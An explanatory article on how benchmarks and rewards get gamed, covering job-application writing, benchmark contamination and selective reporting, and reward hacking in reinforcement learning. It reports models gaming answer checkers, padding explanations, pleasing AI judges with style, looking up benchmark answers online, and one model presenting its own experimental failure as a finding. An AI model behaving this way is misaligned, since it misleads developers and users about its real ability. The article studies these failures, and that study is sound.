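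Cui and colleagues looked for such effects in the real market and found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the launch. They regard this result as preliminary. The two results are compatible because the tool wrote only 16.8% of proposals in that period, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared, and employers still had other information. For this website, the simulated losses are better read as an estimate of what could happen if proposals became useless than as a measurement of what did happen.

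Experiments elsewhere have also found that AI narrows the differences between applicants. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2025) asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, and randomly gave some of them access to ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who did not know about the two groups, rated the letters from students with access 0.22 SD higher on average, though the difference was only weakly significant. Weaker applicants benefited more.

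Using ChatGPT did not clearly improve the students' chances of an interview. It mainly improved the openings and closings of their letters, while recruiters cared most about why the applicant wanted the job. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with explaining this, but it helped them little. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so a current model might help applicants more, and recruiters would then learn even less from a letter.

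In a second experiment, 401 recruiters rated some of the letters. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a university newsletter's summary of the research, reports that the recruiters did no better than chance at recognising those written with AI. When the researchers told them which letters were written without it, the recruiters rated the strong ones more highly and were more likely to invite the applicants who wrote them. Weak and average letters gained nothing, so the disclosure restored only some of the information that letters give about applicants. In the researchers' model of the wider market, the loss of information reduced efficiency by up to 6%.

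Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright tested their model with job candidates and entrepreneurs, who wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. When the writers had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' errors in judging expertise increased by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also wanted about 6% to 9% more of other kinds of information, such as background checks, which cost more than reading a pitch.

Among people from non-English-speaking countries, however, AI helped experts considerably more than non-experts, and evaluators judged expertise more accurately. A likely explanation is that some experts had struggled to express what they knew in English. Banning AI in applications would have made them face that difficulty again.

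## Training AI models to do well on reasoning benchmarks

A company that trains a language model has at least as much to gain from a high score as a job applicant does, because the best results on a well-known benchmark attract customers, investors and press coverage. Most benchmarks are public so that others can check the reported scores, but this also lets developers prepare their models for the test.

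Training on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, is the most direct way to raise a score. Developers can also train on similar questions, release whichever version of a model scores best, or publish only their favourable results. Training on similar questions often builds real ability, but selective publication never does.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It is often accidental, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where people discuss and repost benchmark questions. Developers usually search for exact copies and remove them, but some get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of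 the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one stage of training. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic, and has since fixed the mistake. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data are public, so it is no reason to think that Olmo is more contaminated than models with secret training data.

Reworded questions are much harder to remove. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. The Olmo data include a function that does this with a different method and variable names. A search for matching text will miss that function, but a model that learns from it can solve the exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues call such items semantic duplicates. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of the rest for passages close in meaning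 to test questions, then had another language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of a set of competition problems from Codeforces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure how training on benchmark questions affects scores, researchers trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies or reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the three benchmarks they used, MuSR, asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

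| Benchmark | Extra training | Score on the copied half (%) | Score on the other half (%) | Score on a related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66 | 66 | 28 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 88 | 87 | 28 |
| MuSR | Reworded versions | 88 | 88 | 30 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 37 | 37 | 50 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48 | 43 | 50 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded versions | 39 | 36 | 49 |
| MBPP | None | 46 | 46 | 55 |
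| MBPP | Exact copies | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| MBPP | Reworded versions | 55 | 54 | 67 |

On MuSR, the model's scores rose by more than 20 points even on questions with no copies in the extra training data, so it had not simply memorised answers. But it did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Similarly, job applicants who practise matrix puzzles improve on new matrix puzzles but not on other reasoning tests.

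The MuSR comparison is weaker than it looks. Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective puzzles throughout, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The extra training also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, so some of the gain may come from the quality of those solutions rather than familiarity with the benchmark.

Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises, by 12 points, but training on exact copies did not. Varied versions of a test question can therefore teach a model something useful, while the question itself seems to teach it mostly the answer.

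These experiments used far more test material than a model would normally encounter. A more realistic version mixed four duplicates of each copied question among 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the uncopied MuSR questions than they did after training on clean data. For one of them, part of the gap arose because its score fell during training on clean data.

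Even this dose may be unrealistically high for many benchmarks. The researchers estimated it from MBPP, a set of routine programming tasks that programmers often write about. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. But many developers now generate reworded training material in bulk, which could make duplicates more common in their data than in Olmo's.

A model trained on clean data can still get an inflated score by looking up the answers during the test. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes research on models that search the web while answering. Some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

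Researchers can also estimate how inflated benchmark scores are by writing new questions that resemble the old ones. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was for years a standard test of reasoning in language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note that models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, and conclude that contamination has probably contributed to rising GSM8K scores. Such a drop is good evidence of inflation only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people.

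### Training on similar questions

A developer who expects a model to be tested on school mathematics can train it on thousands of similar problems that are not in the test. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". The model may get better at mathematics, but the training can still make comparisons with other models misleading. If two models reason equally well and only one has practised the format, that one will score higher.

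Chatbot Arena is an unusually clear example. People on this website type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made up of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

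Developers do not have equal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than 30%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for some caution, but the training experiment does not depend on that interest.

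The ARC-AGI benchmarks try to limit the value of preparation by testing models on unfamiliar puzzles that most people find easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation that runs them reports leading scores only on unpublished tasks. Some of those tasks could still leak, because the organisation has to send them to companies' servers to test the companies' models.

Keeping tasks secret prevents direct copying but not practice on similar ones. OpenAI trained its o3 model on the first ARC-AGI benchmark's public puzzles, which were intended for training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 then solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles. Models had previously taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize considered o3's result a real advance in adapting to new tasks, even though the model had trained on similar puzzles.

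Scores on later versions of the test started low again. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, though it spent only $0.20 per task. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small interactive environments in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

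The low starting scores suggest that skill at one version does not carry over fully to the next. The rapid rise that followed could reflect a general improvement in exploring and planning, intensive practice on similar games, or both. Leaked tasks are unlikely to explain such a large jump. R&D World reports that the organisation called the result a step change but not proof of general intelligence, because the environments are limited and predictable, unlike open-ended work.

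Some researchers doubt that the difference between practised and general skill matters much, because if developers can train models on every common task, users will get good results even if each skill is shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their concerns, but want developers to acknowledge that they are no longer testing models on unfamiliar problems. The objection is convincing for routine work, where the next task resembles thousands of earlier ones, but it does not justify using benchmark scores as evidence that a model can reason about something new.

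### Choosing the version that scores best

Developers usually finish with several versions of a model. If they choose one by benchmark score, it will probably be a little worse than its score suggests, because the top score is likely to be partly luck, as it is among job applicants. Singh and colleagues showed how much luck can matter by entering two identical copies of one model in the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

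Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred version. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google in early 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. In their simulations, testing 10 to 20 versions raised the best score by roughly 50 to 100 points, though the paper's figures for this are inconsistent.

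The margins of error around the identical copies' scores suggest a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical versions, the highest-scoring one would land about 22 points above its true level by luck. If the versions also differed in quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring one would land about 46 points above average, with about 35 of those points from higher quality and 11 from luck.

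Selection can therefore give users a model that is better at winning votes in the Arena, even though it does not improve any of the candidates. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, each of which did slightly better than the other on different internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. A company that released the higher scorer would gain nine places, but it might give up some of the skills on which the other version was stronger.

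A similar selection happens across the field. When researchers keep the techniques that improve scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. Bean and colleagues regard this as a form of contamination, because it can happen even if nobody trains on the questions. It is probably the hardest kind to avoid, since comparing techniques is a main purpose of benchmarks.

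### Reporting only the best results

A developer can improve its published results by choosing which benchmarks to report, without changing its model or choosing a different one. Suppose two companies have equally good models, both are tested on ten benchmarks, and chance decides which does better on each. Each company can expect to win about five and can publish only those results. Readers of either announcement will think that company's model is ahead, even though every number is true.

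Test conditions can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but its score on ARC Prize's standard test was 62.7%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its memory between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the harness used for the 99.9% score also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize published both scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five other published figures after launching GPT-6 Astra.

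Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are real results. The higher score, 99.9%, is more useful to a customer who will use the same harness, while the lower one allows a fairer comparison with models that took the standard test. A reader who sees only the 99.9% next to another model's standard score will credit the model with some of what the harness contributed.

Reiter doubts that companies will stop reporting results selectively as long as they treat benchmarks as marketing. In his view, good scores raise a company's valuation, and later criticism by academics does not lower it. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it would explain why problems persist after years of criticism from researchers.

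### Tests based on human psychology

Some researchers hope to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by replacing scattered benchmarks with a broad set of tests like those psychologists use for people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

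Hendrycks and colleagues based their battery on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They adapted the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (points out of 10) | GPT-5 (points out of 10) |
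|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends heavily on the decision to add the ten scores. A model that could never store a new memory could still reach 90%. If the researchers had multiplied the scores instead, on the grounds that every ability is essential, both models would have scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably chose equal weights to reward breadth, but no experiment shows that a point for auditory processing is worth as much as a point for reasoning.

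The battery is a list of abilities with example tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so assessors can use whatever good tests exist at the time. This makes it harder to train a model on the test, but two assessors could reach different totals for the same model.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different scheme, developed at Google DeepMind. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They recommend measuring speed separately from these ten.

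Under this proposal, assessors would first test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty. Developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the assessors would then report what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

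The result would be a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which is more informative than a single total. The paper's profiles are still hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the better existing benchmarks are public and therefore open to contamination.

### Why a test that sorts people may not work for models

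A test that measures an ability well in people may measure something else in a model. Repeating a list of digits is a useful memory test for people because most can hold only a few digits in mind, and those who can hold more tend to do better on other memory tasks. A language model that receives the digits as text can copy them from its input, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence that it could keep track of the details of a long project.

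We also use people's test results to infer abilities that the tests do not measure. Someone who has mastered calculus, for example, must be able to form lasting memories. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be almost impossible in a person. It learned mathematics during training, so it did not need to remember anything new from its conversations. An employer used to judging people could easily assume that a model with excellent exam results can also learn on the job.

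Factor analysis has the same limitation. It identifies abilities that vary together among people, but these may not vary together among models. We also shouldn't assume measurement invariance, which would mean that a test relates to an ability in the same way for people and language models, because the two acquire their skills so differently. Burnell and colleagues themselves think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and they expect these systems to have abilities that people lack.

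Exams designed for people can also mislead when they are used to test models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, because most people would give the same answer, but language models sometimes give a different answer when the wording changes.

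Human tests can still be useful for models. If a system has to solve a certain kind of problem, a test of that problem is informative however the system solves it. Hendrycks and colleagues also test narrow abilities separately because a model's strength in one area can sometimes hide a weakness in another. Test results are weaker evidence for conclusions that go further beyond the tasks in the test.

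### Benchmarks that were weak from the start

Many benchmarks have problems unrelated to rewards. Bean and 28 other expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They looked for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

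- About 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- About 53% presented evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.
- About 38% took at least some questions from human exams or other existing sources.
- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

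These figures do not show that half of all benchmarks are invalid, because a benchmark can be valid even if its authors offer no evidence for it. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their judgements were only moderately consistent, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, training a model towards a weak benchmark may add little to its real ability, even without contamination. Newer benchmarks have similar problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks, of which it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four.

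The lack of statistical tests matters most when models have similar scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a 200-question benchmark has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a company can announce a 3-point lead as a new record when it could easily be chance.

### Benchmark scores and real work

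In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, then graded the results against the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on tasks that required judgement.

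A model that scores 65% may be able to do less than 65% of the job, because the criteria it fails may be the difficult ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A person who did this would have to repeat the experiment, even if the rest were done well.

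The contrast was sharper in a later round. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task.

The comparison cannot show that OpenAI trained its model towards the benchmarks and Anthropic did not, because two models can get the same score on a single index for different reasons. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for the earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. If Epoch's tasks suit one model's strengths, a gap can appear even if both models'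 benchmark scores are accurate.

The small number of tasks, 11 in the first round, is another reason for caution. If the later round was about as large, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 9 points. A difference of 17 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

Another set of professional tasks produced a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. Because even tests that resemble real work rank models differently, someone choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from testing models on that job than from any of these rankings.

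Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, like pupils preparing for the SAT. Benchmark authors also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often design tests to separate new models from older ones rather than to compare models with people. The last two reasons would create a gap even if no developer tried to raise a score.

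### Evidence of real gains

In mathematics, at least, rising benchmark scores have reflected real ability. The best evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved, because a model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the developer trained the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems before it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

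Solved problems are also a selected sample, since companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. This selection doesn't make any of the proofs less correct, and training cannot have faked these successes, but a list of them doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A benchmark complements the list by providing a success rate, though training may have inflated it.

In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, realistic contamination added about 10 points to a score. That is more than enough to reorder closely matched models, but it could not raise a model's score from below 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Benchmark scores are therefore better evidence of large improvements over time than of small differences between rival models. Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains in benchmark scores as partly shallow rather than illusory.

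Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because a computer can check many answers automatically, so developers can give a model a great deal of practice and even use its score as the training reward. Grading a research plan or a graphic is much harder to automate, and the models in Epoch's tests did worst on these tasks. Models are improving on them too, though more slowly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

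## Using a reasoning score as the reward in AI training

In reinforcement learning, developers use a score to change the model itself, not only to choose between finished models. They give the model many problems, score its answers, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the score wrongly rewards some kind of answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer regularly.

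### One training step

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and succeeds twice. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / SD of the group's rewards.

The average here is 0.25 and the SD is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the words in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to the advantages. The developer repeats this for many problems. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

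Developers use a program to check answers when they can, mostly in mathematics and coding. For other tasks, a second model supplies the score. It may be a reward model, which learns from examples to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or a general language model acting as a judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that because the model being trained learns from its own current answers, it can drift towards kinds of answers that the reward model has never seen and scores inaccurately.

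### Where checkers leave a gap

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r**(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the problem, *y* is the answer, *r** is its true quality and *r̃* is the reward. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that raise the reward and lower the true quality. A gap of the same size for every answer is harmless in GRPO. If a checker gave every answer half a point too much, the group's average would rise by half a point and the advantages would stay the same. The trouble comes from gaps that differ between answers to the same problem.

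A checker for final answers doesn't assess the reasoning behind them. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, training strengthens the bad argument that came before it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that when a problem asks for a general rule, models can pass the checker without working out the rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that they often list the right label for each example instead. In such cases, the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls.

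Checking a model's written reasoning as well as its answer can leave a more damaging gap than checking the answer alone. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* using access rules, which allow or block a request depending on ten facts, such as the user's role and any earlier violations. A model had to explain each decision by citing the facts behind it. A program could work out exactly which facts mattered, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation.

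Their true score combines precision (the share of cited facts that matter) and recall (the share of the facts needed for the decision that the explanation cites). Suppose three facts are enough to determine a decision, and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.55. But a checker that tests only whether the cited facts are enough to determine the decision gives this explanation a perfect score.

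The researchers trained copies of a small model with different checkers. All of them started with a true score of 0.73.

| What the checker rewards | How often it prefers the worse explanation | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall (the true score) | 0% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Citing enough facts to settle the decision | 21% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
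| The right decision only | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With the second and third checkers, the models learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant facts. The last checker is no better than chance at judging explanations, but it did slightly less damage. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so this checker gave all the attempts the same reward in 137 of 150 training steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps. A partly informative checker can therefore do more harm than an uninformative one, because it keeps training the model in a partly wrong direction.

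Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings. Checking only whether the facts were sufficient reduced the true score in all ten replications, clearly in seven, though by varying amounts. Using an AI judge did no harm in this experiment. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because all the models were small and explaining access rules is a narrow task.

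Judges can also reward style. Wang and colleagues note that reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour an authoritative tone and neat formatting, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which AI judges accepted stock phrases that only open an argument. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) that learned to produce material so convoluted that its AI judge passed work it should have failed. The researchers fixed this by adding a check on style.

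Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, some think that training is robust to a checker's mistakes and that any hacking comes from the original model, while others think that training amplifies hacking. The type of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct answers still earn more. If the checker instead always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that answer earns as much as a correct one, and training will favour it if it is easier to produce. The experiment with access rules fits this explanation, since random errors weakened learning while predictable leniency encouraged padding.

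### How far a model can optimise an imperfect reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises too hard against an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

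Their simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This does not change the model's weights, but it raises the proxy score in a similar way. The researchers measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones by

*d* = √KL, with KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and log is the natural logarithm. The gold score followed the formula

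*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 5, with a value of 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. Beyond that point, answers with higher proxy scores are worse on average, and at *d* = 10 the whole gain has disappeared.

Reaching the peak in this example would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, which corresponds to a *d* of about 3.2. With the same α and β, the best of 6 answers would score 0.88, the best of 150 would score 1.60 and the best of 60,000 would score 2.16, so most of the benefit comes early. With a β of 0.3, however, the peak would be only 0.83, at about 43 answers. Whether overoptimisation is a practical problem depends heavily on the quality of the reward model.

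For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), with different values of α and β. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so the same *d* represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. In both, larger reward models led to better gold scores. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

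Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed errors can reduce the gain in the gold score but, as with the hiring test, cannot reverse it. Since the gold score fell, either the errors did not meet those conditions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

Later research has asked how much the amount of training data matters. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but they found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

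√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and *K* is how far the developer lets the trained model move, measured as a KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation has nothing more to gain from the data and risks exploiting errors. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

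The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined judge models that write out their assessments and found that results improved with the size of both the judge and the model being trained. It warns that its 16 combinations do not establish a universal law. All this work uses another model's ratings as the final standard, so even a perfect fit would not show how people would rate the same answers.

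### The legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a model trained to sound like a lawyer mostly stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk took Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and used GRPO to train it on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, such as whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. They deliberately chose a reward that ignored correctness:

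reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

They expressed each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped the value at three in either direction. The model was instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
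| Responses with a proper answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The fall in accuracy comes entirely from missing answers. The 65.7% accuracy among the answers given is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model still reasoned as well as before, or better. In a smaller test during the same training run, accuracy among the answers given fell from 54% to 20%, but the model gave only five answers after training.

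When a model writes an essay without giving an answer, Sahoo and Shenk call it strategic abstention. They prove that when a reward ignores the answer, a model that never answers can earn at least as much as one that does. But a model that writes the same essay and then adds an answer earns just as much, so the proof shows only that the model has no incentive to answer, not that it has an incentive to abstain.

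The more mundane explanation is that the model reached its length limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Its responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, and the answer had to come last, so many responses may have been cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help. The reward caused the failure under either explanation, but answers missing because of the length limit are not evidence of a strategy.

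They also tried out four measures that might warn a developer of reward hacking.

- **Goodhart Divergence Metric.** This is the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over recent responses. It ended at −0.020, which means practically no relation.
- **Regret Gap.** This is the rise in the proxy reward minus the rise in the true reward, after rescaling the latter to match how the two moved together early in training. It ended at 1.097.
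- **Confidence Theater Score.** This measures from 0 to 1 how lawyerly a response looks. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98.
- **Citation Plausibility Rate.** This is the share of citations with a believable form, averaged over responses. It ended at 0.107, but only because responses without citations count as zero.

The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On yes-or-no questions this scoring hides the collapse, because random guessing averages zero, the same as not answering. Based on the figures in the table, the average true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, while the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. The Regret Gap depends on the same true reward, and it can grow just because the proxy rises. A developer would have learned more from counting the unanswered questions.

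The other measures have different problems. The Confidence Theater Score depends almost entirely on response length. The reward encouraged longer responses, so the score soon approached its maximum and stopped distinguishing between them. All 12 case names found in one set of responses had a plausible form, but only checking a legal database could show whether the cases exist.

The Goodhart Divergence Metric stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that the reasoning score was a weak measure from the start rather than a good one that training spoiled. Even before training, the more lawyerly responses were slightly less likely to be correct. The experiment used one model, one random seed and a reward that no careful developer would choose. It clearly shows what a bad reward can do, but provides little evidence about how quickly a reasonable one fails.

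### Better reasoning or better recall?

Conversely, a useless reward can seem to work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, with several rewards. They then tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems where the model had scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
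|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any. They also failed to improve most models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. Shao and colleagues suggested that training was bringing out something the Qwen model had already learned. They noticed that it reasoned by writing code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. The model got 60.9% of answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't.

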